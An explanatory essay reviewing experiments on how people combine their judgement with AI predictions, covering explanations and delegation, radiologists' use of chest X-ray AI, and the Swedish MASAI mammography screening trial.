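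All the agents saw three example apartments with the AI's predictions. A randomly chosen group also saw a graph for each feature, showing how the AI's predicted price changed with it. Very old and very new buildings raised the prediction, for example, while buildings from the 1960s lowered it. These graphs are a global explanation, which describes a model's general logic. The agents saw local explanations, which describe why a model gave one particular answer, for the three examples but not for the apartments they had to decide about.

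| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy the agents expected of themselves | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Their actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| AI's average error on apartments they delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation reduced the agents' overconfidence by about a third. They did not become significantly better at predicting prices, but they delegated more, and the overall error fell by 45%.

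Some of that fall came from delegating more apartments, because the AI was much more accurate than the agents. If the errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the extra delegation would have produced about 30% of the fall. The rest suggests that agents also made better choices about which apartments to delegate. The size of that effect is uncertain, since a few expensive apartments can dominate an average in euros.

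The graphs probably did not improve delegation by teaching agents how to price apartments. To check this, von Zahn and colleagues made agents decide whether to delegate one of the four apartments before seeing its features. On these apartments, the graphs did not improve the agents' own predictions. Agents who saw the graphs were also no better at guessing what the AI would predict, and did not rate its accuracy significantly higher. They did change their view of their own ability. They also trusted the AI more, which helped to explain why they delegated more often but not why they delegated better.

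The AI alone had an average error of €113,524, well below that of the agents who had studied its logic. An agent who delegated everything would have done better than most of those who carefully chose what to delegate, and a record of the AI's accuracy would have been a good reason to do so. But people don't always act on such a record. Fügener's participants knew the AI's accuracy and still kept most of the images instead of delegating them.

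### Telling hard cases from easy ones

Lower confidence is not enough to delegate well, because people also need to know which cases they are likely to get wrong. The second experiment therefore measured confidence case by case. Finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans, half of which had ended in default. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 152 after excluding those who were inattentive. They had already tested the predictions on other people, so they knew which loans were hard.

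| | People's accuracy in the earlier test | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

Without an explanation, people were only 2.3 points less confident about the harder loans than about the easier ones. The explanation widened this difference to 5.2 points, but the real difference in accuracy was 34 points, so people were still poor at telling harder loans from easier ones. With the explanation, delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1%, and the accuracy of people and AI together rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

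The second row shows that people already underestimated their ability to judge the easier loans, and the explanation made them underestimate it more. They did not delegate significantly more of these loans, so the experiment doesn't show that this did any harm. It could do harm at work, because experts who doubt themselves may hand over cases they handle well and then lose practice at them, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

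The fall in confidence came mainly from people who said the AI's way of predicting was not especially similar to their own. Von Zahn and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who learns that the AI puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this unimportant, so she begins to doubt her judgement of new clients and delegates those cases to the AI. People who thought the AI reasoned much as they did barely changed their confidence. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers assigned explanations at random but could not assign who disagreed with the AI's reasoning.

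When a person and the AI disagree, the disagreement also doesn't show which of them is wrong. The estate agents were right to lose confidence because the AI was far better than they were. If the AI had learned a false pattern, the same kind of graph could have led competent people to distrust their own sound judgement, a risk von Zahn and colleagues acknowledge. An employer therefore needs to know how often the AI is wrong before using its logic to correct staff.

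A simpler option would be to warn people that they tend to overestimate themselves, but neither experiment tested this. A general warning might lower confidence equally on easy and hard cases. The explanation had roughly that effect when people had to decide without seeing a loan's details.

### Why an explanation may not reveal a mistake

The participants in these experiments chose before seeing the AI's answer. In many jobs the person sees the answer and has to accept or reject it, so they need to know whether this particular answer is wrong. The theorem by Chen and colleagues implies that an explanation alone isn't enough to determine this.

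Their argument starts from how software produces explanations. It computes the explanation, *e*, from the model, *g*, and the case, *x*. The correct answer plays no part. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model has already given the best answer it can, so the explanation contains no leftover information that would improve it. It follows that

P(*z* = 1 | *x*, *g*, *e*) = P(*z* = 1 | *x*, *g*)

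where *z* = 1 means that the model is wrong. In words, adding the explanation leaves the probability of a mistake unchanged. A person who knows nothing about the task can do no better than follow the AI, so the two together can't outperform it.

Knowledge of the task can help a person notice that the model used something irrelevant, such as race when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It can also help them notice that the model used relevant information the wrong way round, for example by treating more education as a sign of higher risk.

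That knowledge can be mistaken. In one dataset, a model that detected fake hotel reviews relied on the word "Chicago". The reviews were of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood, so the word could be a useful clue. Someone who took it for an error and rejected the model's answers could have made the final decisions less accurate.

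Chen and colleagues suggest adding an error rate to the explanation, such as "when 'Chicago' is an important feature, the model is 90% accurate". Someone who knew nothing about hotels could use that. The explanation then sorts cases into groups with different error rates, so the person no longer has to judge the model's reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the information in some experiments so that participants couldn't apply what they knew. Those participants agreed with the AI more often. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since confused people might follow an AI more for other reasons.

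### When people can check the answer

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI's answer appeared above each biography. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. Each participant judged five biographies that the AI had got wrong, mixed with 14 that it had got right.

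The researchers measured difficulty by how much people agreed when they worked without the AI. More than 80% chose the same profession for an easy biography, and fewer than 60% did for a hard one.

On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted slightly more wrong answers. The overall pattern was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy, so harm on hard biographies is only a possibility. Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the wrong profession more often than people who had no AI.

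The explanation therefore helped most when people least needed the AI. It could still be useful to someone who supervises many easy decisions, such as a content moderator, because that person is limited much more by attention than by knowledge.

Some hard tasks have answers that are easy to check. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Vasconcelos and her colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI for complicated mazes, provided they made its answer easy to verify. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. There is no similar way to check whether someone is a teacher or a professor when their biography fits both. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article about the maze research, reports that few existing kinds of explanation take much less work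 to verify than doing the task itself. This supports Fok and Weld's point about checking.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gains. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. In a separate experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the image the score was based on. The table below shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and the accuracy on images without one.

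| | Workers: score only | Workers: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Using the heatmaps took no extra time in either experiment. With them, the workers slightly outperformed their AI alone, which scored 95.6%, and the radiologists slightly outperformed theirs, which scored 82.2%.

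But the two groups improved for different reasons. The factory workers got better both at following the AI and at correcting it. The radiologists followed it more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without the heatmap, so their gain came from fewer false alarms. The heatmap seems to have worked partly by making them more willing to agree with the AI, which helped because the AI was usually right. If a new scanner made the AI less accurate, that willingness would do harm.

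The factory workers probably did better because they had a photograph of a faultless board beside each picture and could compare the two at the highlighted spot. The radiologists had no reference picture beside each X-ray. Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to untrained people online, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heatmaps, as one would expect if the task needed little more than comparing two pictures.

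### Explanations that mainly increase trust

An explanation can make an AI seem competent without helping anyone find its mistakes. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. The researchers had tampered with the AI's data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants saw a local explanation with each of the AI's answers.

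Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. Those who held either belief more strongly switched more often from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches, but this benefit was smaller than the harm associated with the beliefs. If people check the AI less when they hold it responsible for the result, explanations meant to help them supervise it can weaken their supervision.

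This supports a possible mechanism more than it shows that explanations themselves do harm. The researchers randomised only the explanations, not how transparent or competent people found the AI. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could be chance in a sample of 200.

Language models offer another kind of explanation, the reasoning trace, which is text the model produces as it works through a problem before answering. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admissions test. They had picked a set on which the models scored five out of ten.

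| | Answer only | Summary of the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Neither format helped people judge their own performance. In all three groups, people were only slightly more confident about their correct answers than about their wrong ones. The summaries raised trust without raising scores, and a difference between models can't explain this because both groups in the comparison used GPT-5.

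The result for full traces is harder to interpret. The traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and people had to press a button to see its final answer. The lower scores may therefore be due to the button or the quality of the traces rather than their length. A trace may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, so someone who follows every step may still not know why the model gave that answer.

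Explanations improved self-assessment in von Zahn and colleagues' study but not in Fernandes and colleagues'. One likely reason for the difference is timing. The estate agents compared the AI's logic with their own and then had to judge what they could do unaided. People who read a fluent solution while working on a problem can easily mistake the model's competence for their own. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that software ask users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's.

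### How often people and AI do better together

These experiments mostly compare people who saw an AI's explanations with people who used the same AI without them. An employer also needs to know whether to combine people and AI at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find and analyse new studies as they appear, estimates the difference at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

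Within that average, Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining people with AI when the people were better at the task, and losses when the AI was better. Chen and colleagues' argument suggests this is because people who are good at a task know enough to spot the AI's mistakes, while weaker people tend to overrule it at the wrong times. The estate agents fit this pattern, since they did worse than the AI alone even with the explanation.

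### Which explanation helps which decision

For someone deciding in advance which cases to hand over, the evidence best supports a global explanation, seen once before the work starts. It helps by giving people a reason to doubt their own judgement, so it suits overconfident experts working with an AI that has a good record. It would do little for a hospital manager who assigns scans but can't read them, because the manager has no method of their own to compare with the AI's. That manager needs the error records of the AI and the radiologists.

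A local explanation helps someone decide whether to accept a particular answer if it points to something they can check quickly, like a spot on a circuit board. If they can't check it, the explanation may only make them more willing to agree, and the AI's error rate on similar cases would be a better guide.

It is less clear how much a global explanation adds for people who already know that error rate. Von Zahn and colleagues withheld the AI's accuracy from everyone, so their experiments can't show whether the estate agents would still have gained from the graphs if they had known how much better the AI was.

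## Chest X-rays: radiologist, AI, or both

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) told the radiologists in their experiment how accurate the AI was, which von Zahn and colleagues did not do. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

### The experiment

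The study involved 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They diagnosed 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers tested all four combinations of showing or withholding the AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

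In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and saw each patient only once. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (where something other than air fills part of the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it.

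Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to judge every patient from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average probability the panel assigned to it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the panel.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image. Before starting, participants read how it was developed, how accurate it was on various findings and how it compared with radiologists. They also had to look at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and answer questions about it correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

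### Where the predictions helped and where they harmed

When one random patient has a finding and another doesn't, the AI gives the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own estimate would raise this to 88%, so each had information the other lacked.

The researchers measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, counted as 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it was absent. When radiologists had only the X-ray, their average error was 0.226. Clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.003, which was not statistically different from zero.

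With the AI's predictions on the screen, the radiologists took about 4% longer per patient and gave probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. Average accuracy was flat because gains on some patients offset losses on others. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure without the AI. They did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had already been confident that the finding was absent.

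The pattern in the AI's confidence is stronger evidence than the pattern in the radiologists' confidence. Someone who gives an extreme answer once will tend to give a less extreme one the next time, with or without an AI, and this could explain part of the harm to confident radiologists. Sorting patients by the AI's prediction avoids this problem.

A person who combined all the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse after receiving more of it. So the radiologists must have made some mistake in how they used the predictions.

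### A formula for combining two estimates

Agarwal and colleagues describe that mistake with a formula from the economist David Grether. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Let *q* be the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's prediction and *p* the probability afterwards. Then

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* × log *L* + *d* × log [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

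*L*, the strength of the AI's evidence, is how many times more often the AI gives this prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. The weights *b* and *d* show how much the radiologist uses the AI's evidence and their own, respectively. When both weights are 1 and *L* is correct, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability.

The right *L* is hard to find because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image. It compares only patients who would have looked the same to this radiologist, so it measures what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who instead uses the *L* for patients in general counts some of the evidence twice.

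The researchers fitted several versions of the formula to the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. To estimate the correct *L*, they trained a separate model to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. In the version that fitted best, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own.

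Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an opacity at 30%. The AI also gives 30%. About 15% of all patients have the finding, so if the AI is calibrated, a prediction of 30% counts in favour of it:

*L* = (0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 2.43

But suppose the AI's prediction depends on the same shadow. Then it adds nothing to what the radiologist has seen, so the correct *L* is 1 and the probability should stay at 30%. The table shows the result of each combination of errors, keeping *d* at 1 for simplicity.

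| How the radiologist uses the prediction | *L* | *b* | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Under-weights it | 1 | 0.26 | 30% |
| Ignores the overlap | 2.43 | 1 | 51% |
| Ignores the overlap and under-weights it | 2.43 | 0.26 | 35% |

Judging by the participants' decisions, a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding, and so should recommend follow-up when the probability of a finding is above one in three. In this example, ignoring the overlap leads to an unnecessary follow-up, even though the radiologist gives the AI only about a quarter of the proper weight.

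### Why under-weighting alone does no harm

Now suppose the radiologist allows for the overlap and only under-weights the AI. The radiologist's own estimate is 20%, and the AI's prediction is new evidence with a correct *L* of 6. The probability should rise to 60%, but with *b* = 0.26 it reaches only 28%. The radiologist still doesn't recommend follow-up and so loses the benefit of the AI, but the decision is no worse than it would be without the AI. If *L* were 30, the probability should rise to 88% but would reach only 38%. That would still be enough for the radiologist to recommend follow-up, which would be the correct decision.

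In general, a radiologist whose only mistake is to under-weight the AI moves from their own estimate towards the correct one and stops partway. If they cross the threshold for follow-up, the correct estimate must lie beyond it too, so the full evidence supports any change in their decision. A radiologist who ignores the overlap may move too far or in the wrong direction, and so may make a change that the full evidence doesn't support.

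Agarwal and colleagues prove this for *d* = 1. The guarantee fails for any other value, and they estimate *d* at 0.88, which is close to 1 but not equal to it. Giving the AI too much weight can also do harm, but these radiologists gave it too little.

The researchers then sorted the assessments by what ignoring the overlap would do to them if the radiologist gave the AI full weight.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with the AI |
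|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out, which fits the flat average. If the radiologists' only mistake had been giving the AI too little weight, the model predicts that error would have fallen in all three rows.

The evidence for under-weighting is less solid. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's probabilities for over- or under-confidence, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own evidence. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best.

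### Who should read which X-ray

A hospital could use the AI's prediction to decide whether each X-ray goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. This extends the deferral rule, which chooses only between the AI and a person. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the division with the lowest total cost:

*m* × (expected errors) + (cost of the radiologist's time)

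*m* is the cost in dollars of one missed finding, and a false alarm counts as a fraction of a missed finding. A radiologist costs $10 per patient, with or without the AI, and the AI costs nothing. Involving a radiologist is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents errors that would cost at least $10 per patient on average. If a missed finding costs $100, the radiologist has to prevent the equivalent of one missed finding for every ten patients. If it costs $10,000, one for every thousand patients is enough.

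Nobody knows the right value of *m*, so the researchers tried a wide range. These are the results for airspace opacity:

| Cost of a missed finding | With radiologists as they behaved | With radiologists who combine the evidence correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | AI alone decides almost all cases | AI alone decides almost all cases |
| High | AI alone 49%; a radiologist 51%, mostly without the AI | AI alone 21%, radiologist with the AI 79% (at $10,000) |

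Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients. The division with the fewest errors improved on this and saved $4.90 of the $10 per patient, because the AI handled about half the cases. Few hospitals would value a missed finding at less than $100, so the second row is probably more relevant.

Few cases go to a radiologist working with the AI because that combination is seldom the best choice. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's answer, but the AI alone does even better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction, because radiologists don't combine it correctly with the other evidence.

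To divide the work this way, a hospital needs error records for radiologists alone, the AI alone, and the two together at each level of the AI's prediction. As with the deferral rule, it doesn't need to know anyone's reasons. But it does have to measure how the two perform together, because their separate records would have suggested that combining them would help.

The calculation considers one finding at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. Few patients had an AI prediction above 80%, so the estimates in that range are weak. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would perform as they did in the experiment, but they might read the remaining cases differently if they knew that the AI had handled the easy ones.

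Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and Eric Topol have since argued for a similar division of work. In their "case allocation" model, as RSNA describes it, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. They want hospitals to run pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

### Faulty reasoning or a wrong idea of the AI

The results show what the radiologists did with the AI's predictions but not why. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. A radiologist who mistakenly believed that the AI picked up patterns no human can see would be right, given that belief, to treat its prediction as separate evidence.

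If wrong beliefs about the AI are the cause, better understanding of it should help, and the case for assisted reading becomes much stronger. If the cause is faulty reasoning, a radiologist could know everything about the AI and still combine the evidence badly. Hospitals would then do better to divide the work between radiologists and the AI, or to have software combine their estimates. But radiologists who knew that a formula would adjust their estimates might start to exaggerate them.

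The participants knew that the AI used only the X-ray, since the instructions stated this and they had to answer a question about it correctly. But someone can know that the AI uses the same image without knowing how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

An ordinary error record doesn't provide this either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They gave a probability, saw the AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. About half of them knew that the AI was right 76% of the time, and that it correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under. Knowing this made little difference to how they revised. Both groups ended up about 66% accurate, well below the AI.

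Kovach and colleagues point out that these error rates aren't enough to work out the correct answer. A participant who thinks a face looks about 19 needs to know how often the AI is right about faces that look 19 to them. For a radiologist, the equivalent would be a record of how often the finding is present when their estimate and the AI's are both 30%. This is still behavioural understanding, but of the radiologist and AI together rather than the AI alone. A hospital could compile the record without knowing how the AI produces its estimates.

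Knowing the reasons for the AI's prediction might help too. A heatmap could show the radiologist that the prediction came from a shadow they had already taken into account. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this. In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists were more willing to agree with the AI when they saw heatmaps, including when it was wrong.

Radiologists who judge their own accuracy well may also gain more from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists and measured their calibration, meaning how closely each one's average confidence matched their accuracy without the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 percentage points more accuracy from the AI. That is small, but it is nearly as large as the average gain on this measure, which covers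 15 findings and rose by only 0.52 points. The result was not significant under a more detailed measure of calibration. It is also an association, so it doesn't show that training radiologists to judge themselves better would help.

The photograph experiment also casts doubt on the formula. Under the formula, people who are almost certain should barely change their estimates, but when participants put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. The formula captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's revisions, compared with over 90% for rules in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the AI's verdict. Radiologists who see a probability may behave differently from laypeople who see a verdict. The researchers calculated the recommended division of X-rays from how accurate each arrangement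 had been, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

### How far the results carry over to a hospital

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the results, even though no patient's care depended on the answers. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But the participants used the AI for at most a few sessions. Radiologists who work with one for years and learn how their cases turned out might use it better.

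*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in practice to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the AI's positive results and accepted its negative results more readily. They may have given the AI too little weight, or they may have been right to reject many of those results. The rejection rate later fell, perhaps because they had learned when to trust the AI, or perhaps because they had become too willing to agree with it. A trial can separate these explanations better, and the Swedish breast-screening trial tested a division of work on women whose care depended on it.

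The panel is a more serious limitation. Its members saw each patient's clinical history, so the comparison favoured radiologists who had also seen it and was somewhat unfair to the AI, which never saw it. When the researchers replaced the panel's answers with the average judgement of other participants who had seen only the X-ray, clinical history no longer reduced error. History may still be useful to a doctor, but the experiment can't show its value independently of the panel.

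The AI's ranking also depends on the panel. When the standard came from other participants who had seen the patient's history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of radiologists. The finding that the AI's uncertain predictions did harm held up better when the researchers changed the standard.

CheXpert dates from 2019 and reduces every X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels. A better model would change the shares of cases, though not necessarily in favour of assisted reading. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people ignore the overlap and the AI keeps improving. If the overlap is small, assistance helps from the start. If it is moderate, assistance makes people worse while the AI is weak and better once it is stronger. If it is large, assistance is never the best choice, and the work should pass directly from the person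 to the AI. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best unless people learn to use it better.

A hospital that buys a new model therefore can't reuse the division of work that suited the old one. If the new AI also reads the clinical history, which was the main source of information the radiologist had and CheXpert lacked, the overlap between radiologist and AI may grow.

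## Swedish breast screening: an AI score decides how many radiologists read a scan

In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing an AI's predictions did not help radiologists on average. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) instead used an AI's score to set how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. More than 100,000 women took part through the national screening programme, so the trial could measure what happened to patients.

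### How the score divides the reading

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara first scored each one from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning the highest risk of cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

| Score | Radiologists | What they saw besides the images |
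|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score and marks, with a flag on the riskiest 1% of all scans |

At least one radiologist read every scan, however low its score. When the software had marked the images, the radiologists first looked at them without the marks. The software failed to score 0.8% of scans, and two radiologists read each of those, as usual.

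The deferral rules in the earlier experiments assigned each case to either the AI or a person, whereas this rule assigns each scan to one radiologist or two. If the AI scores a scan too low, one radiologist still reads it, but a second does not. The AI alone decides whether there is a second reader, but it only advises on whether to recall the patient.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This is reasonable, but the radiologists could make the same mistake as those reading the chest X-rays, who treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

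### What the trial found

The interim results cover the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, the score separated the scans sharply:

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read for each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Radiologists did 46,345 readings in this group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the comparison group, which was almost the same size. The trial did not time the readings, but at 50 scans an hour the difference would be 4.6 months' work for one radiologist.

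Letting the AI clear the scans it scored from 1 to 7 would have removed another 30,000 readings and missed six of the 244 cancers. There may have been more cancers among these scans, because each was read by a single radiologist who had seen the low score and could have missed some. The AI also analyses only the images, while about a quarter of the recalls among scans scored 1 to 9 happened because the woman had reported a symptom such as a lump.

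*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of its two groups. The main measure was interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between one screening and the next.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
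| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The upper limit was an 18% rise, so the result counts as "non-inferior". The data fit anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more, so they don't establish that AI reduces them, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

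The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its meaning depends on where it came from. If *D* is the rate of cancers found at screening and *I* the rate of interval cancers, sensitivity is

*D* / (*D* + *I*)

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra cancers would not have been found within two years. Some would have been found later, when they were larger. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them raised the sensitivity without helping the patient.

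Some evidence suggests that the extra detection helped. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89). Longer follow-up would show more clearly how many women benefited.

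### What the people in the trial understood

The trial's designers knew how the score had performed in earlier studies, which had run the same version of the software on old scans and found that 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening had scored 10. In the trial's interim results the figure was 85%, so the earlier finding held fairly well in a new setting. Dividing the work this way didn't require anyone to know why a scan scored 4 or 10.

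The radiologists knew a little more about each case, because the marks showed them where the software had found something suspicious, though not why. They could look at the spot and judge for themselves.

Under the trial's rules, radiologists were to recall women whose scans the AI flagged as among the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists had the final say, and they used it to reject more than half of the AI's most urgent warnings.

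Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the AI had not made radiologists defer to it too much. But a change in that rate can only be a sign that radiologists trust high scores too much. Trusting low scores too much would lead to missed cancers, so the interval cancer rate is better evidence, and it is reassuring.

The trial tested the scores, the marks and the reduced reading together, so it can't show which of them produced the gain. But it did measure how the radiologists and the AI performed together.

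### The argument that a good record is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors can be justified in using a tool that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without knowing for certain why it steadies mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong.

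London concluded that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, testing whether something works matters more than explaining it. Because less accurate models put patients at risk, he called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings some benefit that makes up for the errors. His conditions were that hospitals use a model only for the task it was validated for, keep auditing it, and test it against standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. MASAI comes close to such a test.

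Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a system's benefit to patients depends on how doctors respond to it as well as on its accuracy. Doctors may reject good advice from a system they find opaque, so a less accurate model that they understand could do more good. The paper applies London's phrase to those who always put accuracy first.

This is a good objection to choosing an AI by its accuracy alone, and the chest X-ray experiment supports it. But it is a reason to test doctors and software together, which London also wanted and MASAI did. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Cynthia Rudin's claim that interpretable models can often match opaque ones. MASAI provides no evidence about that claim because it compared an opaque AI with no AI.

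The comparison with drugs has a weakness that matters more for the division of work. An AI's output can change when its maker updates the model or when a hospital replaces the machine that takes the images, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital and every year.

### When conditions change

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues saw this happen with a Google AI (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They ran it silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, using thresholds based on scans from about eight years earlier. At one screening service, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

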